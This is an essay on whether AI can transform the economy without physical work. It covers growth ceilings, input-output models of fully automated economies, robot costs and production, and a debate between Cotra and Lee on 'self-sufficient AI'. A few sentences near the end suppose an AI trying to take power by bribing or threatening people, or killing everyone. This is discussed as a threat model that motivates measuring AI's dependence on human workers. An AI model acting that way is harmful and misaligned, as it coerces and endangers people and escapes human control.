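Binder replies more directly to the bottleneck argument. He points out that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can all help with it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

An example shows that the arithmetic is sound. In an economy with 20 tasks and one worker on each, where no task can replace another, output equals the amount done of the scarcest task. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 20 workers can do the last one. They complete 20 times as much of it, and total output rises 20-fold. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which machines never learn 5 per cent of tasks. When σ is 0.3, their formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain, largely because it leaves out the workers freed by automation.

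It is less clear whether real workers could do the last task. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient through the night. Some of the 19 freed workers would be bad at all of these. Jones and Tonetti add that once everyone is doing the remaining tasks, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Binder expects that somebody will have automated those tasks too by then.

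The reply is also much weaker if AI does only remote work. If people still do a fraction h of all tasks, moving everyone to those tasks multiplies the number of workers on each by 1/h. This multiplier is 20 if one task in 20 remains, but only 2 if half remain. On Barnett's count, 66 per cent remain, so the multiplier is about 1.5. Binder gets a large multiplier because he assumes that general AI will operate robots, which leaves very little for people to do.

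### Capital and retraining

Jones and Tonetti's calculation in effect leaves every displaced worker idle, which is too pessimistic beyond the first few years. With their own numbers, where σ is 0.5 and GDP divides equally into cognitive work, other work, and capital, unlimited cognitive work raises output to 1.5 times its present level. If all the displaced workers then take up physical work, the amount of physical work doubles and output reaches twice its present level. If the capital they use also doubles, output reaches three times its present level. Retraining without new equipment therefore achieves only a third of the extra gain.

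| Estimate | Displaced workers | Capital | Output compared with no such AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Do nothing else | Stays the same | 1.2 times (σ = 0.3) |
| Epoch AI | Half move to physical work | Left out, so in effect it keeps pace | 2 to more than 10 times |
| Binder, one task in 20 | All can do the remaining task | Machines build more machines | 20 times |
| Korinek, Jones and colleagues | Look for other jobs, slowly | Grows when returns rise | 1.02 to 1.3 times by 2030 |

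The last row comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper that is the most careful treatment of both problems. It sets σ at 0.5, leaves out advances in robotics, and follows the US economy only to 2030. Its "cognitive" occupations employ 62 per cent of workers, far more than could work remotely, because they include nurses and teachers. In its three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI.

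In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of all cognitive work by 2030. The 32 per cent gain depends heavily on how quickly investors supply capital. It falls to 21 per cent if they respond slowly to higher returns and rises to 43 per cent if they supply unlimited capital at the current rate of return. Cognitive workers struggle to change occupation, and nearly 18 per cent of them are unemployed. Those still working earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI, while wages in other occupations are about a third higher. This gap would give a displaced accountant a strong reason to train as an electrician, but the training takes years.

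### Whether this would be transformative

Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI is a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave no figure for output, but past growth can serve as a rough scale. According to Conversable Economist, US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, which multiplies income by about 20 over 150 years. At that rate, income takes 35 years to double, 70 years to quadruple and 116 years to grow tenfold.

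By this measure, Barnett's pessimistic doubling falls well short. American incomes have doubled about four times since 1870. Doubling them within ten years would be extraordinary, but it would only make people about as rich as they already expected their grandchildren to be. His tenfold case would be large enough. With his figure of 34 per cent of tasks, and half of the displaced workers moving, the ceiling on growth reaches tenfold only if σ is above about 0.83. Korinek and colleagues mention estimates above 1, but the values in their model, in Jones and Tonetti's, and in Epoch AI's own are all much lower. The economic claim, that AI can't transform the economy without doing physical work, therefore looks right about the direct effects of automating remote work.

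AI that directed people's physical work would raise the ceiling somewhat, because the ceiling is proportional to P. The cautious guesses are that better advice would multiply P by 1.2 and better organisation would multiply it by 1.5. Together they would multiply P by 1.8, which would raise Barnett's pessimistic result from 1.9 to about 3.4.

High growth rates can look transformative even when the ceiling on output is modest. GDP grows by 15 per cent in the last year of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and in Epoch AI's model growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. At 20 per cent a year, output doubles in less than four years. If the ceiling is two or three times today's output, growth that fast can't last a decade. The industrial revolution, by contrast, raised the growth rate for centuries.

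### Faster research and the invention of robots

All these ceilings assume that the supply of physical work changes only when people switch jobs. But remote AI could also do research, including research on robots. Better robots would raise P without more people, so they could lift the ceiling much further than additional remote work could.

How soon they arrived would depend on bottlenecks in research. Suppose that useful general-purpose robots are 20 years away at today's pace, and that half of the work of inventing them is desk work, such as designing grippers and writing control software, while the other half is building and testing prototypes. The formula for the economy can also be applied to this research. If σ is 0.5, unlimited desk work at most doubles the speed of research, so the robots arrive in ten years at the earliest. If the laboratory also doubles its technicians and test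 robots, the wait could fall to five years. If σ is 0.8, unlimited desk work alone could in principle cut it to 15 months.

Robotics may have a higher σ than most fields, because simulation can replace some physical trials. OpenAI's robot hand did nearly all its practice in a simulator. Simulators help less with parts that wear out, such as the forearms of Figure's humanoids, because someone has to run them until they break.

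Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds very little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than without AI. This is partly because they assume that research takes the same share of GDP with or without AI and uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy. A robotics laboratory uses far more programming than the average business, so cheap remote work should help it more. Their model also omits any effect of new ideas on automation, which is the effect that matters here. They describe their result as probably a lower bound.

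Jones and Tonetti do include that effect, which they call a flywheel. Research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some in research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, this effect builds so slowly that annual growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improved as quickly as those in the computer industry, annual growth would approach 10 per cent by 2040.

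Robots have improved more slowly than computers, partly because human engineers have had to do the design, programming and analysis. Remote AI would remove that constraint, but robots would still have to be built and tested, which is slower. In the example of the 20-year wait, an AI that could at most triple output by itself might still bring capable robots forward by 10 or 15 years. Once factories could make those robots in large numbers, the supply of human workers would no longer limit P.

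## Models of an economy that runs without human workers

Once robots can do physical work as well as people, the economy's growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. Damon Binder estimated that speed from government data on what American industries buy from one another. He found that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output about once a year.

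Economists who have modelled full automation also expect it to change growth greatly. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. This fits the economic claim that AI can't transform the economy without doing physical work, though "production" here includes desk work too.

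### How an input-output table works

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American table, for 2017, covers about 400 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

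A simple model economy has only two industries, steelworks and machine factories, and labour costs nothing. Each machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a machine factory makes one machine a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| Needed each year | To make 10 tonnes of steel | To make one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | none | 10 tonnes |
| Machines in use | 1 | 1 |
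| Replacement machines | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest when 50 are in each industry. The steelworks then make 500 tonnes, which is what the factories need to build 50 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines and the other 40 add to the total, so the economy grows at 40 per cent a year. If 80 machines were in steelworks, the remaining 20 would build only 20 new ones. Growth would fall to 10 per cent, and three quarters of the steel would be surplus.

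The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it makes. In this example, an economy that builds m machines a year has 2m in use, half of them in steelworks. If g is the growth rate, then:

m = 0.1 × 2m + g × 2m, so g = 0.4

The first term on the right is replacements and the second is growth. If each new machine starts work immediately, the economy doubles in ln 2 / g, or 0.693 / 0.4 ≈ 1.7 years. A model with 400 industries has 400 such equations, and a computer finds the highest growth rate that satisfies them all and the mix of industries that achieves it.

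### What slows the doubling

*The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out Binder's calculation in full and adds the obstacles one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. The last column is for factories that run day and night, with breaks for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Years to double, equipment used as now | Years to double, running day and night |
|---|---|---|
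| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on growth at Binder's central price of $30,000 each. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, his figures show the doubling time rising from about 11 months to 18 with factories running day and night. That is a considerable slowdown, although he says the increase would not affect growth significantly.

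Construction time matters more when output doubles every ten months than in an ordinary economy, because steel that sits in an unfinished factory for two years could have gone into machines that doubled more than twice. Binder assumes that building materials wait six months on average before they become useful. This implies about a year of construction, since the last materials arrive shortly before the factory opens. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

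Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower his growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. Doubling the world's equipment would take roughly as much copper as people have ever mined, and the copper content of mined ore has already fallen from 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

Oil is harder to replace. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. If the economy ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, it would double in about 1.5 years instead of 0.9, before allowing for construction time or consumption. With nuclear power, it would double in about 1.4 years. Binder accepts that four hours of storage won't keep a factory running through the night, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

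Consumption has the largest effect in the table. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months. He expects competition to push reinvestment higher. If full reinvestment gave a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvested everything would, after two years, have more than twice the output of an initially equal country that reinvested half.

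Other assumptions make the estimated growth too slow. The estimate leaves out new technology and keeps production methods that companies chose when workers were expensive. A 1947 steel mill with many workers and little equipment might suit an economy with cheap robots better than a modern mill does. When Binder let industries drop their offices, use older methods and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, his central estimate fell to between four and eight months, before accounting for consumption. He is less sure of that figure because nobody has run a modern economy on a mix of methods from different decades.

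Physical output also differs from GDP. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from about 1 per cent of output to 17, and construction from 5 to 20. Such an economy could double its number of excavators every year while its number of dentists stayed the same. Binder doesn't convert his result into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. His figures therefore aren't directly comparable with Jones and Tonetti's ceilings on GDP. But if the machines later switched to building homes, hospitals and household robots, people would soon notice the extra output.

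All of this depends on machines being able to do the work. Binder says that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation won't happen, which makes it a claim about technology rather than economics. That is mostly right, but his own forecast also rests on a claim about technology. He can use input-output tables to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, but not to determine whether robots can do physical tasks such as rewiring a pump.

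### The robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder's argument that machine labour would be cheap starts from a simple sum. A robot that replaces a worker on $30 an hour, for every hour of the year, does work worth

$30 × 8,760 hours = $262,800

If the robot costs $30,000, it pays for itself in 0.114 years, or about six weeks.

The price is a forecast for mass-produced humanoids, based on the similarity between their parts and a car's. Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized robot. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current cost of a humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make so few of them.

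The calculation also assumes that the robot works at a person's speed, never stops, and needs no repairs or supervision. Suppose it performs like the towel-folding machine in the French laundry, at 68 per cent of a worker's speed for 18 hours a day. Its work is then worth about $134,000 a year. If one attendant on $30 an hour looks after four robots, supervision costs $49,000 a year per robot. If annual repairs cost as much as the robot did, that is another $30,000. About $55,000 is left, so the robot pays for itself in six or seven months.

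That would still be an excellent investment. But if the robot cost $100,000 and repairs rose in proportion, attendance and repairs would cost $149,000 a year, more than the work was worth, so the robot would never pay for itself. The result depends much more on how often robots break than on their purchase price.

Even the original calculation doesn't mean that the number of robots could double in six weeks. A robot's earnings can buy a second robot only if somebody has built one, which takes factories, steel and electricity. Robot-making is only 1.4 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so most of the delay comes from the rest of the economy. Each robot's earnings would also fall as more robots competed for the same work.

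### The jobs that machines would have to do

An economy that puts everything into growth needs welders, machinists, electricians and people who build power stations. It needs almost none of the waiters, teachers, doctors and babysitters that people often mention when they doubt that AI can replace workers. Binder took the occupations that such an economy would use, broke them down into tasks with the O*NET database, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

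| Kind of task | Share of the work | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary without human staff, or possible remotely | about 53% | Software, where anything is needed |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | AI connected to the machine's controls |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a cheap drone that carries them |
| Manual work | 33% | Robots |

The remote tasks are mostly routine, such as recording data, filling in forms and coordinating other people. Their share is much higher than Barnett's 34 per cent for the whole US economy, but the two figures aren't comparable because Binder counts only the heavy industry that growth requires and includes tasks that would disappear.

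About half of the manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit a robot. Another 32 per cent is outdoor work such as construction, which is less predictable but often coarse and heavy. The remaining 18 per cent of the manual work, or about 6 per cent of all work, is installation, maintenance and repair. This is the hardest to automate because every breakdown is different and the faulty part may be behind something else.

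Binder expects three kinds of task to be automated last. The first is handling floppy things, such as the bundles of wire that run through a car. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires, but none can lay out a whole bundle. The second is work by feel, such as fastening a connector inside a cabinet where no camera can see it. The third is anything that takes the full dexterity of a human hand. He guesses that if engineers had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few per cent of tasks and could automate a larger share only awkwardly.

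His main answer is to change the work. A factory can send out a complete power room that needs only a few connections, and a technician can replace a faulty module and repair it later at a bench. New equipment can have pins that guide parts into place and plugs designed for a gripper. Aircraft maintenance already relies partly on replacing parts. Changing the work helps least with existing pipes and cables, which were designed for human hands.

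The figure of a few per cent is also a guess. Binder judged that construction tasks look like work machines could do, but he did not grade them one by one. GPT-6 Astra's 11 failures to insert a plug suggest that making ordinary connections could also belong on his list of leftover tasks, at least for now. People, including workers freed from other jobs, could do the leftover tasks while engineers worked on automating them, so an economy with some human workers could still grow quickly.

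### Building the first robot factories

Today's economy is unbalanced, like one with too many steelworks. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any capable robots. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. At first, investors would compete for machinery and builders, so prices would rise and factories might hire more people.

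This schedule assumes that engineers already know which robots to build. Binder thinks they could work that out during the build-out, since AI systems operating the first robots could report what went wrong and help design better ones. But designing a robot and building a factory for it can only partly overlap, because a company that builds a factory for a robot whose elbow fails after a month will have to rebuild part of the factory.

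Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, approached the question from the parts a robot needs. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid in the estimate needs six, so existing suppliers could support at most

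3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about 30 times the output of 2025, and suppliers could expand. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became very useful at the end of 2027 and demand surged, making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Making ten million a year would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West.

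Their estimate leaves out robots that help to build robots and assumes that ordinary human engineers run everything, so it is fairly cautious. It still makes Binder's figure of a few years look possible. It doesn't confirm his growth rate, because the hard part of doubling an economy is expanding its power stations and steelworks, which they didn't study.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect fully autonomous robot factories to follow the stage in which AI directs human workers. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, so a group of factories would reproduce together, with some machines making parts for others. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because most existing equipment suits human bodies, but more specialised shapes would later be cheaper.

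Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. The first uses the output of US manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of about two years, which Davidson and Hadshar shorten to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night under better management. The second is a payback calculation like Binder's. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, which they lengthen to about a year because rapid growth would require new factories.

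The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and their second is close to his payback sum. Both calculations also assume that all output is reinvested. Davidson acknowledged in a reply to readers that if people kept consuming 80 per cent of output, doubling would take five times as long, or about five years.

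They expect growth to speed up as companies learn to make robots more cheaply. Based on other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. A third stage, with tiny machines that copy themselves in days or weeks, is far more speculative. The case for it rests mainly on how fast insects and rats breed.

### Chips, mines and customers

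Some readers of Binder's work think computer chips would hold growth back. Chip factories are among the most complicated in the world, and expanding them depends on specialised machines that take a long time to make. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could spend much more on them with little loss of growth. Data centres account for only 0.5 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy he models. An automated economy could also use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make.

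But spending more doesn't immediately produce a machine that only a few engineers know how to build. A small part, such as the reducer, can delay a large industry, and a table of 400 industries is too coarse to reveal such parts. Binder says he has not studied chip production in detail. The objection is more serious for the first few doublings than for the long run, when suppliers would have had time to expand.

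Mines raise a similar difficulty. A critic of Forethought's estimate pointed out that a new mine usually needs more than a decade of exploration and study, then over four years of planning and construction. Davidson answered that a three-year construction period doesn't limit growth to one doubling every three years. If the economy doubles annually, it can start eight times as many mines in each three-year period as in the one before. This is correct, but companies would have to start mines years before anyone needs the metal, and they can mine only where there is ore. Permits could also hold up many mines at once.

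Another objection is that nobody would want so many goods. One sceptic asked who would buy a car every other day. In the calculations, however, most of the output is machinery for building more machinery, so growth doesn't depend on consumers as long as the owners want to keep expanding. They might want to for a long time if they were competing for military power, but it is less obvious why they would if they only wanted to sell things to people.

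Ordinary wants could still absorb much more output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is about 3.3 doublings. Demand may therefore limit how long rapid growth lasts, but it is probably sufficient for a transformation as large as the industrial revolution.

Governments could also forbid automated factories or slow them with regulations. Binder replies that some other country would accept them and become much richer and stronger. That is plausible if one country can build the whole system alone, but less so while the chips and gears come from a few places that could refuse to sell them.

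### Self-sufficient AI

Binder's economy can grow quickly even if people still do a few per cent of the work. Ajeya Cotra has proposed a stricter milestone, "self-sufficient AI". In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined it as AI systems that, with their supporting chips, power stations, robots and factories, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz for silicon, make chips and put up buildings to hold them.

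Self-sufficient AI therefore requires physical work by definition. That makes it a useful alternative to arguing over AGI, a term Cotra tries to avoid because people stretch it so easily. Someone who cares about physical work can forecast self-sufficiency, and others can use "AGI" to mean AI that does desk work. Cotra focuses on self-sufficiency for a different reason, which is that AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon shut down too.

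The milestone also depends on what people have let AI do. If an AI could run a power station but people had never given it the robots to do so, the system would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects companies to automate their own production within a couple of years of being able to, because it would be faster and cheaper.

In a post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided automation into three stages. At "adequacy", machines can just about produce something in an industry without people. At "parity", removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached even the first stage, since tractors still need people to run them. Cotra expects AI to pass all three stages in AI research first, then learn to operate robots and run mines and chip factories. In her account, capable robots are a result of more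 general AI, not a prerequisite for it.

In January 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee disagrees by decades. In their debate, Cotra and Lee gave these forecasts:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | more likely than not | very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | | less than 10% |
| Even chance | within 10 years | about 50 years |
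| Never | | 10 to 20% |

### Bodies or brains

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. Robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and the robots use too much energy and break too often.

Teleoperation helps to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software. A person in a virtual-reality headset has guided NEO, a household humanoid from 1X, through loading a dishwasher, fetching a bottle and folding laundry. NEO was slow and clumsy, but its body could evidently do the work when a person controlled it. This supports Cotra's view for light housework. It leaves open whether such a robot could dig a trench or loosen a rusted bolt. The demonstration was also too short to show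 whether the robot would still work after a year.

Lee also accepts that robots' bad hands might not matter much if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. The two sides are therefore closer on hands than they first appear, and differ mainly over reliability.

### Who repairs the robots

Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. He suspects that steel and plastic may never match some of these abilities.

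How much that matters depends on how long robots last and how hard they are to repair. If a fleet grows by 80 per cent a year and robots last ten years, factories must replace 10 per cent of them annually and add 80 per cent, so they make 90 new robots for every 100 in use. If robots last only one year, factories must make 180, which is only twice as many. Binder's economy could easily make that many, because robot-making is such a small part of it.

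If robots lasted a week and nobody could repair them, factories would have to make 5,280 a year for every 100 in use, nearly 59 times as many as in the first case. Robot-making would then grow from 1.4 per cent of output to most of it. Lee is therefore right that robots which fail within a week would be ruinous, but robots don't have to last nearly as long as people.

Repair could also make a short-lived robot viable. If it broke down after every 150 hours and another robot could replace the motor in three hours, repairs would take 2 per cent of the fleet's time. If each repair took 75 hours, they would take a third. But repair is the kind of work that Binder expects to be hardest to automate, and a self-sufficient system would have no people to do it instead.

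### What nobody has written down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing, and much of this knowledge isn't in any manual.

Cotra answers that companies will want to train AI on this knowledge because chips are so profitable, and that future AI will be better at working things out by experiment. Lee doubts the first point, since routine work in chip factories is already largely automated and replacing the remaining staff might not make the machines run much faster. Cotra replies that the larger profit would come from building more factories, which is difficult now because there aren't enough trained people.

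Lee's thought experiment removes all the experts at once, whereas companies would probably hand over the work gradually. An AI that had spent five years helping technicians with a machine would have seen most of the machine's common faults. Once it had learned a setting, every copy could use it. Rare faults are the greater danger, because an AI might not encounter them until after the last experienced technician had left. Waymo's errors have disappeared slowly, which suggests that there could be many rare faults.

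### How many people would have to stay

Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She thinks it may later need only thousands, to do odd jobs that robots can't. Lee thinks thousands would be far too few, because the odd jobs would be spread across so many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, someone has to be at that mine.

For example, suppose AI relies on 200,000 sites with 20 jobs each, and robots can do 99 per cent of the work. The remaining 1 per cent would keep only 40,000 people busy. But if every site must have someone present at all hours, covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people per site working 40-hour weeks. That is 840,000 people in total, most of whom would spend their shifts waiting.

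Lee seems right that an estimate of thousands of people is too low unless the sites can share people or wait for them to arrive. Making the robots more reliable, so that they do 99.9 rather than 99 per cent of the work, wouldn't reduce the number of people needed if each site still needed someone on call. The number would fall sharply only if a site could go days without a person, so that one crew could travel between several sites.

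Cotra wants researchers to measure this dependence by mapping every step in AI production and counting the people at each one. She cares about the number because an AI trying to take power could more easily bribe or threaten a thousand people than a million.

### What would change their minds

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to at least 100 million that are cheap and easy to repair. The parts-based estimate suggests that manufacturing alone could be quicker, but making the robots durable could take longer than building them. If annual output reached 10 million after three years and then doubled every year, factories would build 150 million in four years, counting the year of the first 10 million.

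Both would watch the number of humanoids and the quality of their hands, and Lee would focus particularly on cost and repair. He expects specialised machines to take over most of a job while a person carries the parts, so he would take rapid progress without many humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robots stopped improving.

General models that could barely steer a wheeled robot in 2025 were placing objects with real robot arms by the autumn of 2026, which supports Cotra's view that better AI can make existing bodies more useful. The rapid growth in humanoid production is weaker evidence, because most buyers still want humanoids for research or publicity. A better test of Lee's doubts would be how many of those robots are still working a year later and how many people it takes to keep them running.
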